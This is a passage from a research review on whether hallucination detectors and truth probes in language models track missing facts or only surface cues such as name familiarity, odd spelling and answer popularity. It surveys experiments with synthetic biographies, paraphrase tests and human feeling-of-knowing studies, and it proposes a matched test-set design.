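Part of the gap between the two kinds of error follows from how the researchers defined them. Suppose reliance on the name had nothing to do with correctness, so that right and wrong answers had the same spread of divergences, half of them above the average. Every unassociated error would then fall below the average. A detector that flags low reliance would rank such an error correctly against all the right answers above the average and, by chance, half of those below it, for an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. On associated errors, it would score 0.25. The scores would differ widely even though the detector could not tell errors from correct answers overall.

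In the real data, unlike in this example, only 16% of LLaMA's errors exceeded the average for correct answers. Unless a few extreme cases inflate that average, errors really do depend less on the name than correct answers do.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they assigned labels guarantees some resemblance between associated errors and correct answers in how attention carries information from the name. They reply that corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also disrupts both groups in similar ways, and they treat this as independent confirmation. The confirmation is only partly independent because the name, attention and the last token are successive stages of recall, so an answer that depends on one will usually depend on the others. The popularity figures are better support because the labeling did not use page views.

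Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar result without masking. They put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to several models and took the majority answer of ten attempts. They then measured how often the entities in the question and the answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. For example, if 100 articles mention the question's entity, 60 mention the answer and 40 mention both, the measure is 40 / 120, or one third.

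The models were more confident and consistent when this overlap was high, even when they were wrong. On the two open models where Wang and colleagues could test a full range of detectors, including probes, every detector got worse as the overlap rose. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

In a second experiment, the facts were certain to be missing because the researchers invented 20,000 people and trained small models on only half of them. They also varied how strongly a surname predicted details such as a birthplace. When the link was strong, the models confidently assigned people in the other half the details that went with their surnames, and detectors again did worse.

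### Wrong answers when the model holds the fact

An associated error doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Cheang and colleagues took one answer to each prompt, and a model that says Obama was born in Chicago may well say Honolulu when asked another way. In the questions about pairs of scientists described earlier, Hu and colleagues found that the models got both separate facts wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. The low scores on associated errors may therefore combine real failures to notice missing facts with cases where the model held the fact and there was nothing missing to notice.

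Kim and colleagues come closer to this distinction by separating errors that some rewording corrects from confident errors that persist in every version. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed about a third of each kind (35.6% and 34.2%), so on average their miss rate hardly depended on whether the knowledge was accessible. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty, the persistent confident errors fell from 36% of errors to 4%, and the methods missed half of those that remained.

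Uncertainty methods that use a model's internal states did better on persistent errors than on correctable ones, regardless of how many paraphrases the researchers used to label the errors. This pattern would appear if the methods detect missing facts, but it would also appear if they detect unfamiliar names and persistent errors more often concern obscure subjects.

### Popular but wrong answers

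The familiarity of a possible answer can also affect how a model responds. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. Across the three topics, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right one. About 20% to 40% of its wrong answers appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

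| ChatGPT's errors | Film directors | Song performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |

The medians show a strong pull toward popular answers for birthplaces, where the model knew least and kept naming the same few cities. The pull doesn't appear for films, where the typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one.

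Ni and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. When ChatGPT answered questions about films and songs incorrectly, its confidence rose with the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer. The correlations were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs after controlling for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. The correlation was weaker in the other five models (0.14 to 0.46), and for birthplaces it was close to zero or slightly negative. The subject's popularity had little correlation with confidence for films and songs (about 0.1 or less).

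The overconfidence they found therefore has more to do with the answer and its association with the subject than with the fame of the person or film in the question. Asking two questions about the same person holds the subject's name constant, but a detector given the answer can still use how common that answer is. Popularity alone is quite useful for this. When the researchers used it to correct the models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

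### Restating known facts

If a detector measures knowledge, its score for a known fact should stay much the same when the fact is worded unusually. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with true and false statements, some made by joining a question to a right or wrong answer. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, negated the statements, or machine-translated them into French and Spanish.

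They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens this is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token given the earlier ones)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, perplexity correlated closely with how often a statement's word sequences appear in that data.

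The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in score means that true and false statements had become harder to separate inside the model, rather than that an old probe failed to transfer. On simple statements, two kinds of probe and Llama 3.1 8B's own true-or-false judgment all scored at least 0.96 at first, then got worse as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in all four model families but varied greatly, with a standardized slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B.

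Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain every drop in scores. Translation left perplexity about the same but lowered scores more than expected from the other changes. Some machine translations may have changed the meaning, and a typo in a name can make it unclear whom a statement is about. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural and that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that are both faithful and unusual.

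The decline was at least as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form (a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for the full set). But the typos may have left the model unable to answer them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which generates paraphrases to test factual consistency, reports that many correct answers become wrong under at least one of five rewordings with the same meaning. This measure exaggerates the typical effect, since a model with an independent 10% chance of failing each rewording would fail at least one of five in 41% of cases. Still, researchers can't assume that a model that answered the original question can also answer a reworded version.

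A detector that flags a reworded question may correctly predict a wrong answer even though the model's parameters still hold the fact. To separate unfamiliar wording from missing knowledge, a test should include only reworded questions that the model still answers correctly.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how much a model's internal representation of a fact changes when the question is reworded. They compared activations for the original question with those for versions that changed its wording, format, context or language, and removed the shift common to all facts. They divided the remaining shift by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type to get *d*. The stability score is 1 / (1 + *d*), with *d* averaged over the later layers. A score of 0.5 means that the remaining shift is, on average,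 as large as the typical distance between two such facts.

Among the 16 models, average scores on factual questions ranged from 0.302 for OLMo-2 1B to 0.638 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These scores correspond roughly to *d* = 2.3 and *d* = 0.57, so in OLMo-2 1B, rewording a fact moved it more than twice the distance between two separate facts. Larger models weren't always more stable. In Qwen2.5, for example, the score fell from 0.445 at 14 billion parameters to 0.394 at 32 billion.

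Stability also predicted accuracy on other versions of a question. Shi and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly in their original form, held out one kind of change at a time, and measured stability on the others. The model answered 83.8% of the held-out versions correctly for stable facts and 66.3% for unstable ones. Instability may therefore indicate that a model knows a fact only weakly. Training frequency may also explain the link, since facts that appeared more often could be both more stable and easier to recall.

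### Truth signals that survive rewording

Some truth signals depend heavily on a question's original wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied five models deliberately trained on wrong answers. In all five, a direction meant to mark honesty scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original style, but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Such training may teach a habit tied to particular phrasings, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary errors.

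In other studies, the signals held up well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe trained on plain answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions. This was an easy test, since the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise". *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested a larger change by applying probes trained on English or Hindi to Hinglish, a mixture of the two. These probes scored between 0.876 and 0.991, usually within 0.05 of a probe trained on Hinglish.

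This result is hard to reconcile with the drop that Haller and colleagues found after translation into French and Spanish. Hinglish may be easier for models because it keeps much of the vocabulary of both Hindi and English. The two studies also used different models and statements, so we can't tell from their results how much language matters.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements in layers 4 to 10 scored close to zero on negated ones because it consistently reversed true and false. Probes from the middle layers classified negated statements well. The early probes may respond to whether the words in a statement usually go together, as "Paris" and "France" do, while the later ones also reflect the word "not".

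### Signals beyond the name

Negation also helps show that truth probes use more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences alone and compared it with published probes on Llama 2. The classifier and the probes learned from plain and negated statements about cities, then classified negated statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false. The classifier was right half the time, the same as chance, while the probes were right 96% and 99% of the time. A probe that responded only to words that usually go together would do badly on this test, because true negated statements often pair words that don't usually go together.

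Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested whether probes trained to detect invented names, dates and citations also work on mathematics, which involves few names. They had models write long, detailed answers, used Claude with web search to mark which names, dates and citations were made up, and trained the probes to flag these token by token. The same probes separated wrong mathematics solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. Training small additions to the model along with the probes raised the AUROC to 0.88 on both.

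Recognizing people's names can hardly explain this result, but two features of the experiment make it less decisive. The probes were also trained on trivia answers marked right or wrong, so they had learned from more than invented entities. And each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions tended to score higher. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a 200-token solution would set one off 18% of the time and a 1,000-token solution 63% of the time. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more mistakes, so length could explain part of the result.

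The probes also worked on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC, so much of what they detect is not specific to what the writing model knows. Obeso and colleagues also note that many errors wrongly connect real entities, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, and so contain no invented name to flag.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of the information a probe uses. In 12 models, they blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed. They called the case question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it did not. When they gave the model only its own answer, without the question, the probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored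 ones.

An answer-anchored verdict can't come from the familiarity of the name in the question, but it could still come from the answer's style or familiarity. Ni and colleagues found that the answer's familiarity is linked with confidence.

Question-anchored cases had more correct answers and more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues infer that probes rely on the link between question and answer when the model has the knowledge, and on the answer alone when it doesn't. The way they formed the groups may produce some of this pattern. If blocking the question tends to push a probe toward "wrong", its verdict will change mostly on answers it first judged right. Those answers would be classed as question-anchored, so that group would contain more correct answers even if there were only one mechanism.

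Another of their experiments gives better evidence that probes use more than the subject's fame. They took questions the model had answered correctly, replaced the subject with one from another question, and kept the answer. In question-anchored cases, this changed the probe's prediction far more often than replacing random words did. A probe that only registered whether a name was familiar should rarely change its prediction when the new name is equally well known. But the new subjects came from randomly chosen questions, so many were probably less famous than the originals, which could explain some of the changes.

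## Experiments that control what a model has been taught

When a test compares questions about different people, some difference in fame or wording may always remain. Researchers can avoid this by deciding for themselves what the model learns. The strongest design has four steps:

1. Invent a large number of facts and write a question about each.
2. Pick half of the facts at random.
3. Train the model on text that states only those facts.
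4. Run the detector on the questions about both halves.

Chance alone decides which facts the model could have learned, so the spelling, topic and wording of a question can predict its label only by luck. A question-only baseline should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5. With *n* questions in each half, luck spreads the score of any fixed rule around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²)).

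The AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.013 with 1,000 questions in each half and 0.063 with 42. A detector that scores 0.60 on the larger set has therefore almost certainly found something in the model. When the taught questions are chosen at random, the question itself contributes nothing to the score, so there is no need to subtract a baseline, as Seo and colleagues had to.

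Researchers can make the comparison stricter by adding a second copy of the model and teaching each copy a different half of the facts. Each question then has an answer that only one copy could have learned. Comparing a detector's scores for the same question in the two copies cancels the effect of every fixed property of the question exactly, not just on average.

A model may not learn every fact it is taught. If it learned 90% of the taught facts and guessed none of the others, a perfect yes-or-no detector of missing knowledge would flag all the withheld facts and 10% of the taught ones, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95. Dropping the unlearned facts from the taught half could make the two halves differ, because those facts may have longer names or rarer answers. With two copies of the model, researchers can keep only the questions that the copy taught the fact answers correctly and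 the other copy misses. Every remaining question then appears among both the taught and the withheld facts.

### Withholding people or single facts

The invented facts might be about people, such as a James Frida Zhu who was born in Shanghai, studied statistics and lives in Cairo. Researchers could leave half of the people out of the training text, or include everyone but leave out half of the facts about each person.

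| What the training text leaves out | String oddness | Name familiarity | Fact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole people, at random | equal on average | differs | differs |
| Single facts, at random | equal on average | equal, if every name appears equally often | differs |

If whole people are left out of the training data and all the names come from the same source, a detector can't use odd spelling to separate the taught people from the withheld ones. But it can still score 1.0 just by recognising names, because the training data includes everyone in one half and no one in the other. Leaving out single facts removes that cue, because a question about a taught fact and a question about a withheld one can concern the same person.

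The number of taught facts per person has to be fixed. Suppose each person has six facts and the researchers toss a coin for each one. Some people will end up with five or six taught facts and others with one or none. A question about a taught fact will then concern someone with 3.5 taught facts on average, and a question about a withheld fact someone with 2.5. A detector that merely counted how often each name had appeared would reach an AUROC of about 0.73. Teaching exactly three of the six facts about everyone brings this down to 0.5. (It also means that anyone who knows which three facts about Zhu the model was taught can work out the rest, so a probe's training and test questions should concern different people.)

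One kind of familiarity remains unequal. A sentence that states Zhu's birthplace also puts his name next to words about birth, so withholding the birthplace removes that combination from the training data too. A detector could respond to the combination without detecting the fact itself.

### Synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created the method that most of this work uses. They generated 100,000 people with unique names and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They drew most details independently, but each person's employer determined the city where they worked. This is a problem for a test of ignorance, because a model that knows the employer can work out the city without having been taught it.

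Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, removed that link by giving each invented person six independent attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. First and middle names come from a list of 900 common names and surnames from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million combinations. They trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on about 64,000 of these people. With the default settings, the model saw roughly 32 biographies of each person. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, five of which were kept for testing for each person, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence it had memorised.

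Learning went through three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as which majors exist. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level of an ideal model that knows these statistics but nothing about any individual. It began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. There are 100 possible majors, so a model with no information about a person should give each major about a 1% chance. Shortly after the plateau, as the model acquired knowledge about the people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate about the others, in the sense that it favoured particular wrong answers. Its average loss on these unseen people (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true answer)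 rose above the level that an even spread of probability would produce.

The model was still less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about people who were, and Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "can be detected to some extent". Both groups' names come from the same lists, so odd strings can't explain the difference. Name familiarity can still explain it, because both the full names and the facts about the unseen people are new to the model.

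The plateau could help separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of facts about the person. During the plateau, the model has already been trained on several texts about each person but has learned almost nothing specific about them. If a probe could then distinguish these people from people absent from the training data, it would be detecting that their names had appeared in training, since there would be hardly any facts to detect. Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence and did not train such a probe.

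Researchers can also control how often each person appears in the training data. In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. After training, the model answered confidently and correctly about these "celebrities" but was right only about half the time about the others. By also withholding single facts, researchers could fill all four cells of the table of familiarity and knowledge, including celebrities whose birthplace was withheld and rarely mentioned people whose birthplace the model has learned.

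### Fictional authors and events

Training a model from scratch gives researchers full control over what the model is taught, but the model can do little except complete biographies. Other researchers add invented facts to an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of texts).

Maini and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built such a set to study unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model. GPT-4 wrote profiles of fictional authors and 20 question–answer pairs about each. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes how researchers use the set. They fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, try to erase 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with reference models trained without those authors. Erasing 10% gives 400 questions whose answers one model had the chance to learn and an otherwise similar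 model didn't. A detector could be tested on this contrast, but the reference models saw nothing about these authors, so the names are also new to them.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to separate learning facts from memorising word sequences. It contains documents about fictional events, written in the style of web pages, and questions about those events. The documents are closer to the text models are usually trained on, but the paper reports that realistic fiction of this kind is difficult to make.

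A detector can count a learned habit as knowledge of a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) injects triples into a model, such as an invented drug, "Hoibalbali", that cures an invented disease, and then checks how far the new association has spread by asking whether Hoibalbali is also the cure for malaria. A model that says yes has learned to produce the drug's name whenever a question mentions a cure. In a random-teaching experiment, such a model would seem to know the taught fact, but its answer would be weak evidence that it had connected the drug with the right disease.

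In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. If those answers are "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer. A model's response to a question about a withheld fact therefore depends partly on its fine-tuning examples and needs careful interpretation. Kang and colleagues define unfamiliar examples as ones that introduce concepts beyond the model's knowledge, which combines unfamiliarity with lack of knowledge, whereas teaching randomly chosen single facts would separate the two.

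No study published in 2026 or earlier seems to test a detector on single facts withheld at random. The closest is Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented people, which withheld every fact about some of them. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that their biographies could be used to test detection methods, but leave this to later work.

### The feeling of knowing in people

Psychologists have studied a similar confusion in people for decades. The feeling of knowing is a person's sense that an answer is in memory, before or without recalling it. According to an early theory from the 1960s, people have an internal monitor that checks directly whether the answer is stored, as a computer can find a file name in a directory without opening the file. Later experiments gave good reasons to doubt this theory.

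In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, whose answers hardly anyone knows by heart. Some problems came up many times, so people gradually learned the answers. For each problem, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was too little time to recall the answer before choosing. They earned far more for a correct retrieval, but had only 1.4 seconds to begin giving it, compared with 20 seconds for a calculation.

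Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw whole arithmetic problems and how often they saw the separate parts. The feeling of knowing an answer had at first seemed to rise with actual knowledge of it, but it depended on how often people had seen the parts. When a familiar pair of numbers appeared with a different operation, people were as likely to think they knew the answer as they were for the original problem, even though they had never learned the new answer.

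Another possible explanation for this result is that people mistook the altered problem for the original and started to recall the original's answer. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this by making problems familiar without making their answers familiar. A quarter of the trials used special problems, which people had to answer only two times in seven. The other five times, the screen went blank as soon as they chose whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. The researchers randomly assigned numbers to problems separately for each of the 25 participants.

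People chose to retrieve on the special problems as often as on normal problems that they had looked at for the same total time, even though they knew the answers to only 9.6% of the special problems, compared with 25.9% of the normal ones. Exposure time had a very strong effect on the choice (*F* = 459), and the type of problem had no detectable effect beyond it (*F* < 1). If the choice depended on partly recalling the answer, people should rarely have chosen to retrieve on the special problems.

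Familiarity was still a good guide overall. Across all problems, the match between choosing to retrieve and being able to was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the basic experiment while recording brain activity. The activity differed between successful retrievals and calculations within 180 to 280 milliseconds of the problem appearing. The researchers interpret this early difference as reflecting how easily the brain processes a familiar problem. On that interpretation, a recording can predict success without containing any trace of the answer.

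Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated the feeling of knowing an answer from the ability to recall it. Participants learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word from the first. Seeing the first word again in an unrelated task strengthened their feeling of knowing the second but didn't help them recall it. Generating the second word instead of reading it improved recall without strengthening that feeling. The separation was less clear for general-knowledge questions, where priming either the question or the answer strengthened the feeling of knowing.

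### Knowing from what comes to mind

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that people instead base the feeling of knowing on how much comes to mind, and how easily, when they try to retrieve the answer. On this account, they cannot tell directly whether what comes to mind is correct.

Thirty students each memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. They saw each string for one second, then spent 18 seconds naming colours. They then reported as many letters as they could, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing if any was wrong. Next they rated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and then tried to pick it out of eight strings.

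| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Among strings with the same number of correct letters, each additional wrong letter tended to raise the feeling of knowing while lowering the chance of recognition. The ratings still predicted recognition well overall because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct. When most of what comes to mind is correct, a rating based on how much comes to mind will look like a measure of knowledge.

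Koriat had found the reverse in an earlier study, where people matched English antonyms with antonyms in unfamiliar languages. Higher confidence went with correct matches on pairs that most people got right, and with incorrect matches on pairs that most people got wrong. The confidence judgments may well have had the same basis in both cases, with only the choice of items changing whether they looked accurate. The apparent accuracy of the familiarity detector described at the start also depends on the choice of items.

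*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) combines the two explanations. In their model, familiarity with the question has its effect early. The retrieved information matters later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to justify a search.

The method carries over to language models, although the results are not evidence about them because their memory works differently. The special problems of Schunn and colleagues suggest how to control for the familiarity of a combination of a name and a type of fact. The training text can mention Zhu's birthplace without saying where it is, for example by noting that he visits it every summer. The combination then appears equally often in training whether or not the model is taught the answer.

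Geva and colleagues found that a familiar name calls up many associations in a language model. A detector might respond to the number of these associations rather than to the absence of a particular fact. If so, its score for a withheld fact should change with the number of other facts the model has learned about the same person. Researchers could test this by teaching a model one, three or five facts about different people, then asking it for the same untaught detail about each person. A detector that responds to the missing fact should flag it equally often in all three groups.

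### How taught facts differ from ordinary ones

The models in these experiments are small or old. Zucchet and colleagues used a model with 44 million parameters, and the unlearning study used Phi-1.5B and Llama 2 7B. These results may not hold for a model thousands of times larger and trained on most of the public web.

Fine-tuning a larger model doesn't fully solve this, because it can damage the model's existing knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Further training on people already in the model's training data did not cause a collapse.

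Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured similar damage in pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5 1.5B. They taught the model about a set of invented people by further training on text, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the questions about one attribute, such as a person's major, concerned people the model hadn't been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for people it did know fell by more than half. Accuracy on real-world questions dropped too. The damage grew quickly when the fine-tuning data had no questions about that attribute for people the model knew, but slowly if some were included.

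This matters for labels, since a fact taught before such fine-tuning may no longer be available afterwards. It also matters for detectors that read activations. Dang and colleagues found that learning new facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name, and that training on a small amount of known facts at the end restored it. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention barely changed during fine-tuning and traced the damage to the MLP layers. Their models and training text were very different, so both may be right. Either way, a probe could pick up a side effect of the teaching that wouldn't occur in an ordinary model.

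Teaching a model about invented things can also make other signals of familiarity less reliable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked models whether various things were real and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Before training on documents about false facts, the average probability of "real" was 0.938 higher for real things than for invented ones of the same type. After training, the gap was 0.620. The probability for real things stayed at about 0.95, so for invented ones it must have risen from roughly 0.02 to 0.33. A method that used the prompt instead of training kept a gap of 0.842. If fine-tuning makes unknown names seem more real, a detector of unfamiliar names will do worse on the fine-tuned model than on the original, and researchers could easily miss that it depends on names.

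Template text is also much more uniform than real text. In the biographies, every sentence names the person and states one fact, and each fact is either absent or repeated many times in different words. A model's knowledge of real people varies more, since it may have seen a birthplace only once, early in training, or found two sources that disagree. Because the biographies' attributes are assigned independently, they also lack the strong associations that lead models to wrong answers about real people, though Wang and colleagues restored some of them by linking surnames to birthplaces.

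## A worked design for a test set

Researchers can randomise what a model learns only if they train it themselves. To test a detector on a finished model, they have to match the questions instead. The design below illustrates how. Its example questions are untried, and its predicted scores come from arithmetic, not experiments.

The test set covers five groups of people: basketball players, musicians, politicians, writers and scientists. It most closely resembles Brzezinka's sets of famous, obscure and invented names, but it also includes questions about famous people that require facts the model lacks, and questions that put known facts in unusual wording.

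### Five conditions

The examples assume a small model that knows which high school Michael Jordan attended but not which one Tim Duncan, another famous player, attended.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Famous name, known fact | Which high school did the basketball player Michael Jordan attend? |
| Famous name, unknown fact | Which high school did the basketball player Tim Duncan attend? |
| Obscure real name, unknown fact | Which high school did the basketball player Leo Barnhorst attend? |
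| Invented name | Which high school did the basketball player Wilson Brown attend? |
| Known fact, altered wording | Wich hihg scool did the baksetball player Michael Jordan atend? |

The typos leave the name intact, so the altered question contains odd strings but still has a familiar name.

Jordan may be more famous than Duncan, and a detector could use that difference. To prevent this, the test set includes two questions about each famous person. Suppose the model knows Jordan's high school but not his mother's first name, and knows Duncan's mother's first name but not his high school. Each name and each type of fact then appears once as known and once as unknown. A detector scores exactly 0.5 if it reacts only to the name, reacts only to the type of fact, or adds the two reactions together. A detector could still react to how often a name and a type of fact have appeared together, and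 only randomised teaching can rule that out.

### Choosing and labelling the facts

A type of fact is suitable if public records give one short answer for each person, there are many possible answers, and the model knows the answer for some famous people but not others. High schools and mothers' first names probably qualify for a small model. A player's sport doesn't, because the model will know it for nearly every famous player.

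The tester asks each question in ten phrasings and samples three answers to each phrasing. A fact is "known" if at least 27 of the 30 answers are right and "unknown" if none are. The rest form a middle group. If the answers were independent, getting none of the 30 right would rule out success rates above about 10%. With the six answers that Simhi and colleagues used, getting none right would rule out only rates above about 39%. Altered questions stay in the set only if the model still answers them correctly.

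The labelling rule favours detectors that measure agreement between sampled answers, because every "known" fact has already passed a test of consistency. Using fresh samples for the detector avoids scoring it on the same answers that set the labels, but doesn't remove the advantage, because facts with unstable answers have already been excluded from the "known" group. The detector's scores on the middle group show how much it depends on this advantage.

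Refusals need their own category. Brzezinka found that a strict judge marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's explicit refusals as factually correct. Most of these refusals concerned unfamiliar people, so the familiarity probe seemed to predict errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.409. Telling the model to give its best guess during labelling avoids much of this problem.

Automatic grading also needs checking by hand. Simhi and colleagues examined 40 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 13%. For obscure people, the grader must also make sure that an answer isn't about someone else with the same name. Li and Shi instructed their judge to check this. It could use any background knowledge to reject a claim, but had to verify a claim before crediting it.

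### Matching the questions

Matching known and unknown questions takmore than equal numbers of each. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) used 100 "knowable" questions about geography, history, science and biography, and 100 "unknowable" ones about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and fabricated citations. A classifier could probably sort much of this set into the two groups by topic alone.

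A better method is to change only the name. The instructions for generating questions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) call for replacing the real name in a factual question with a fictional one of the same type and keeping every other word. The question must still read naturally. The fictional names come from a set of questions about fictional universes, so a tester using this method would need to check that the model doesn't recognise them.

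Real and invented names should also match in language and in token count, measured with the tested model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Spelling can still give clues after this matching. In Brzezinka's follow-up, token count alone separated real from invented names at only 0.50 to 0.57 in each topic, but the letter-pattern classifier still worked fairly well. Inventing names by combining the first names and surnames of different obscure players would make their letter patterns more like those of real names.

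Common names such as Wilson Brown almost certainly belong to someone. Adding "the basketball player" narrows the search for a real match to player databases, sports archives and the web. If the search misses an amateur player with that name, the label will usually still be right, because the model is unlikely to have learned anything about him.

### Holding out topics and templates

The tester trains probes on questions about basketball players, musicians and politicians, and keeps questions about writers and scientists for the final test. The test questions also use sentence templates that don't appear in training. All questions about one person stay on the same side of the split, and so do the plain and altered versions of a question.

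A probe trained only to separate famous people from invented ones can succeed using name recognition alone. The training questions should therefore include all five conditions, with enough famous people in both the known and unknown groups that a probe relying on name recognition would perform poorly.

A question-only baseline then uses the same training and test questions as the detector. On the balanced questions about famous people, it should score close to 0.5, and a clearly higher score means the matching has failed. A high baseline score is harder to avoid when the test compares obscure people with famous ones, because fame is itself a property of the question.

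### What three imaginary detectors would score

Suppose there are three yes-or-no detectors: one for odd strings anywhere in the question, one for names the model doesn't recognise, and one for missing facts. Each flags 95% of the questions that have the property it detects and 5% of the rest. Assume that odd strings appear in every altered question, in half of the questions with invented names, and nowhere else. Assume also that the model recognises every famous name and none of the obscure or invented ones.

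The table gives the AUROC for each contrast. Above 0.5, the detector tends to flag the group in the left-hand column.

| Group to flag | Compared with | String oddness | Name recognition | Fact knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, unknown | Famous, known | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Obscure, unknown | Famous, known | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Invented | Famous, known | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Famous, unknown | Known, altered wording | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
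| Obscure, unknown | Famous, unknown | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Invented | Obscure, unknown | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Known, altered wording | Famous, known | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All unknown | All known | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Three contrasts are enough to tell the detectors apart:

- **Name recognition and fact knowledge:** compare unknown with known facts about famous people (0.50 against 0.95).
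- **String oddness and name recognition:** compare obscure people with known facts about famous people (0.50 against 0.95).
- **String oddness and fact knowledge:** compare unknown facts about famous people with known facts in altered wording (0.05 against 0.95).

The contrast between invented and famous people, which many studies rely on, gives the detectors of names and of missing facts the same score.

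The bottom row pools all the questions, with equal numbers in each condition. The name detector doesn't respond to missing facts, but it scores 0.80 here because two of the three unknown groups have unfamiliar names.

Real detectors will fall between these extremes. For example, a score of 0.93 for separating obscure from famous people and 0.62 for separating unknown from known facts about famous people would suggest that a detector mostly recognises names but has some ability to tell which facts the model knows. With too few questions, the 0.62 could be due to chance.

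### Sampling error

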